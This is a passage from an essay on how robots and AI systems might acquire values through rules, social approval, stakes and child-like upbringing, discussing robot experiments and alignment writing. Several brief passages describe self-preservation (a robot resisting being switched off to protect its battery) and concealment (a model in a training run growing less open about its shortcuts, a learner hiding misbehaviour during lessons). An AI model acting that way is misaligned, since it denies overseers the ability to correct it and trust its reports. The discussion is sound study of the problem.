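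An explicit rule also has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Baxter obeyed its rule about Tan's blocks only because its designers had programmed it to obey bans. GPT-6 Astra followed Hoang's definition because earlier training with rewards had taught it to follow instructions. So explicit rules seem to supplement reward rather than replace it, because they specify what the agent should do but don't motivate the agent to do it.

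### Growing up in a community

Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil proposed in 2018 that robots could develop ethical conduct through socialization. They wanted robots to learn what the people around them find socially acceptable, instead of starting with moral dilemmas on which people disagree. Children, too, learn to wait their turn and not to grab before they consider what justice requires.

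The history of human norms gives this idea some support. Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, argues that social approval and disapproval have helped pass on norms since early in human history, and that theories of cultural evolution have neglected this reinforcement. If communities have long used approval to teach newcomers their norms, it is reasonable to try the same method with a robot.

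The difficulty is that children don't just absorb what their community approves of. According to Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development*, they distinguish morality from convention and can disagree with authorities and prevailing norms. For example, a child may accept that a teacher can allow pajamas at school but deny that the teacher could make hitting someone all right. Most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, although cultures differ on whether people may use force to defend their honor or to obey an authority. Children's views also keep changing as they grow up and acquire new concerns.

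NormGym shows what a newcomer misses when it learns only from approval and disapproval. The red cross for a violation would have looked the same whether an agent had stood in the wrong part of a queue or knocked over a resident. A model could learn from the crosses that both were forbidden, but not that only one hurt somebody. It would have no reason to think that the community could change the rule about queues but not the one about knocking people over.

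This is a problem with socialization through sanctions alone. Parents also explain why hitting is wrong and point out that the other child is crying, and children argue back. A robot that received explanations and could observe harm would have more to learn from, though it would also need some reason to care about the harm.

### Having something at stake

Some philosophers doubt that a robot could care about anything. The enactivists who objected to Deechee's preset likes hold that things have value only for a being that has to sustain itself. On this view, a child who touches a hot cup is harmed, but a robot that receives a reward of −1 when this happens loses nothing, because the reward only determines how its program changes. If an engineer reversed the sign of every reward, the robot would learn to spill tea on children and be no worse off.

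This is a good argument against reading feelings into a reward, but it is less convincing about values. People care about many things that cannot affect their survival, such as what will happen to their grandchildren after they die, and some give up their lives for others. An enactivist could answer that only a being with a life of its own can extend its concern to anyone else's. Behavior alone could not settle that dispute, because a robot with nothing at stake might act just as a living being would.

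Deechee's case suggests that giving a robot a goal it could fail to reach would make a practical difference, even if its existence were not at risk. Deechee learned to say "no" with a smile because it had no goal that a prohibition could frustrate, so being interrupted did not set it back.

A stake in its own survival could even make a robot less safe. If it had to protect its battery to survive, it would have a reason to resist anyone who wanted to switch it off. It might also leave the tea next to the child whenever its battery was low. Self-preservation alone does not explain how living things came to have values that go beyond it.

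### Raising an AI like a child

Turing's idea of educating a machine like a child has returned in proposals for AI systems far more capable than these robots. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers a hypothetical AI that learns roughly as a brain does. He argues that if people can act in ways that lead to a good future, sufficiently humanlike machines probably can too, and that if people can't, the outcome will be bad anyway. Such machines would need good social motives, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how to write the code for those motives.

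Even with a good upbringing, that code would still be necessary. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* warns that an AI of this kind with the wrong reward function would become callously indifferent to human welfare. People who think humans learn most of their values from experience, starting from only a few simple drives, would expect upbringing to have more influence.

The robot experiments partly support Byrnes. Teaching could not have stopped Deechee from reaching for forbidden boxes, but the French robot arm learned from people's angry faces to avoid an object, because its designers had let people's reactions control where it reached. Anyone who proposes raising an AI therefore has to specify what will make its caregivers' reactions matter to it.

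Researchers have given this question little attention. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) observes that most work in AI and related neuroscience is about how rewards change a learner, and very little is about what should count as a reward. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls training signals deeply underexplored and expects that engineers can still learn about them from the brain.

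The experiments provide much less evidence about a long upbringing. The robots' lessons lasted from minutes to two weeks, while the children Kochanska studied still did not tidy up eagerly most of the time when they were nearly four. Byrnes also points out that an AI would have no human body and would not develop at a child's pace among other people. Even an AI with a faithful copy of a child's drives might therefore develop differently.

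Unlike infants, today's language models have read an enormous amount about human conduct before anyone praises or corrects them. Byrnes accepts that they behave to some extent as if they had approval reward, since they learned by imitating people who have it. Optimists see this as a reason to hope that the models can be taught good values. Pessimists consider the resemblance fake or fragile and expect it to break down as the models become more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, because he does not expect language models to lead to AI with fully human-level abilities.

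People could raise a language model with much more explanation than praise. The robot experiments support this, since Baxter learned more from being told "that's mine" than the TurtleBot could learn from a button press. Hoang's definition likewise changed GPT-6 Astra's behavior immediately, though he did not test whether the change would last once the instruction was removed.

A capable learner could also hide its misbehavior, which none of these robots could do. The model in Google's training run became less open about its shortcuts, though nobody meant to teach it that. Someone raising such a model would have to avoid punishing it for being candid, and could not treat good behavior during lessons as proof that the lessons had worked. It would be safer to start with a small robot. Researchers could give it drives for approval and sympathy, teach it to keep hot tea away from a child-sized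 doll, and then leave it alone in the room while it was still learning and knew they had gone.
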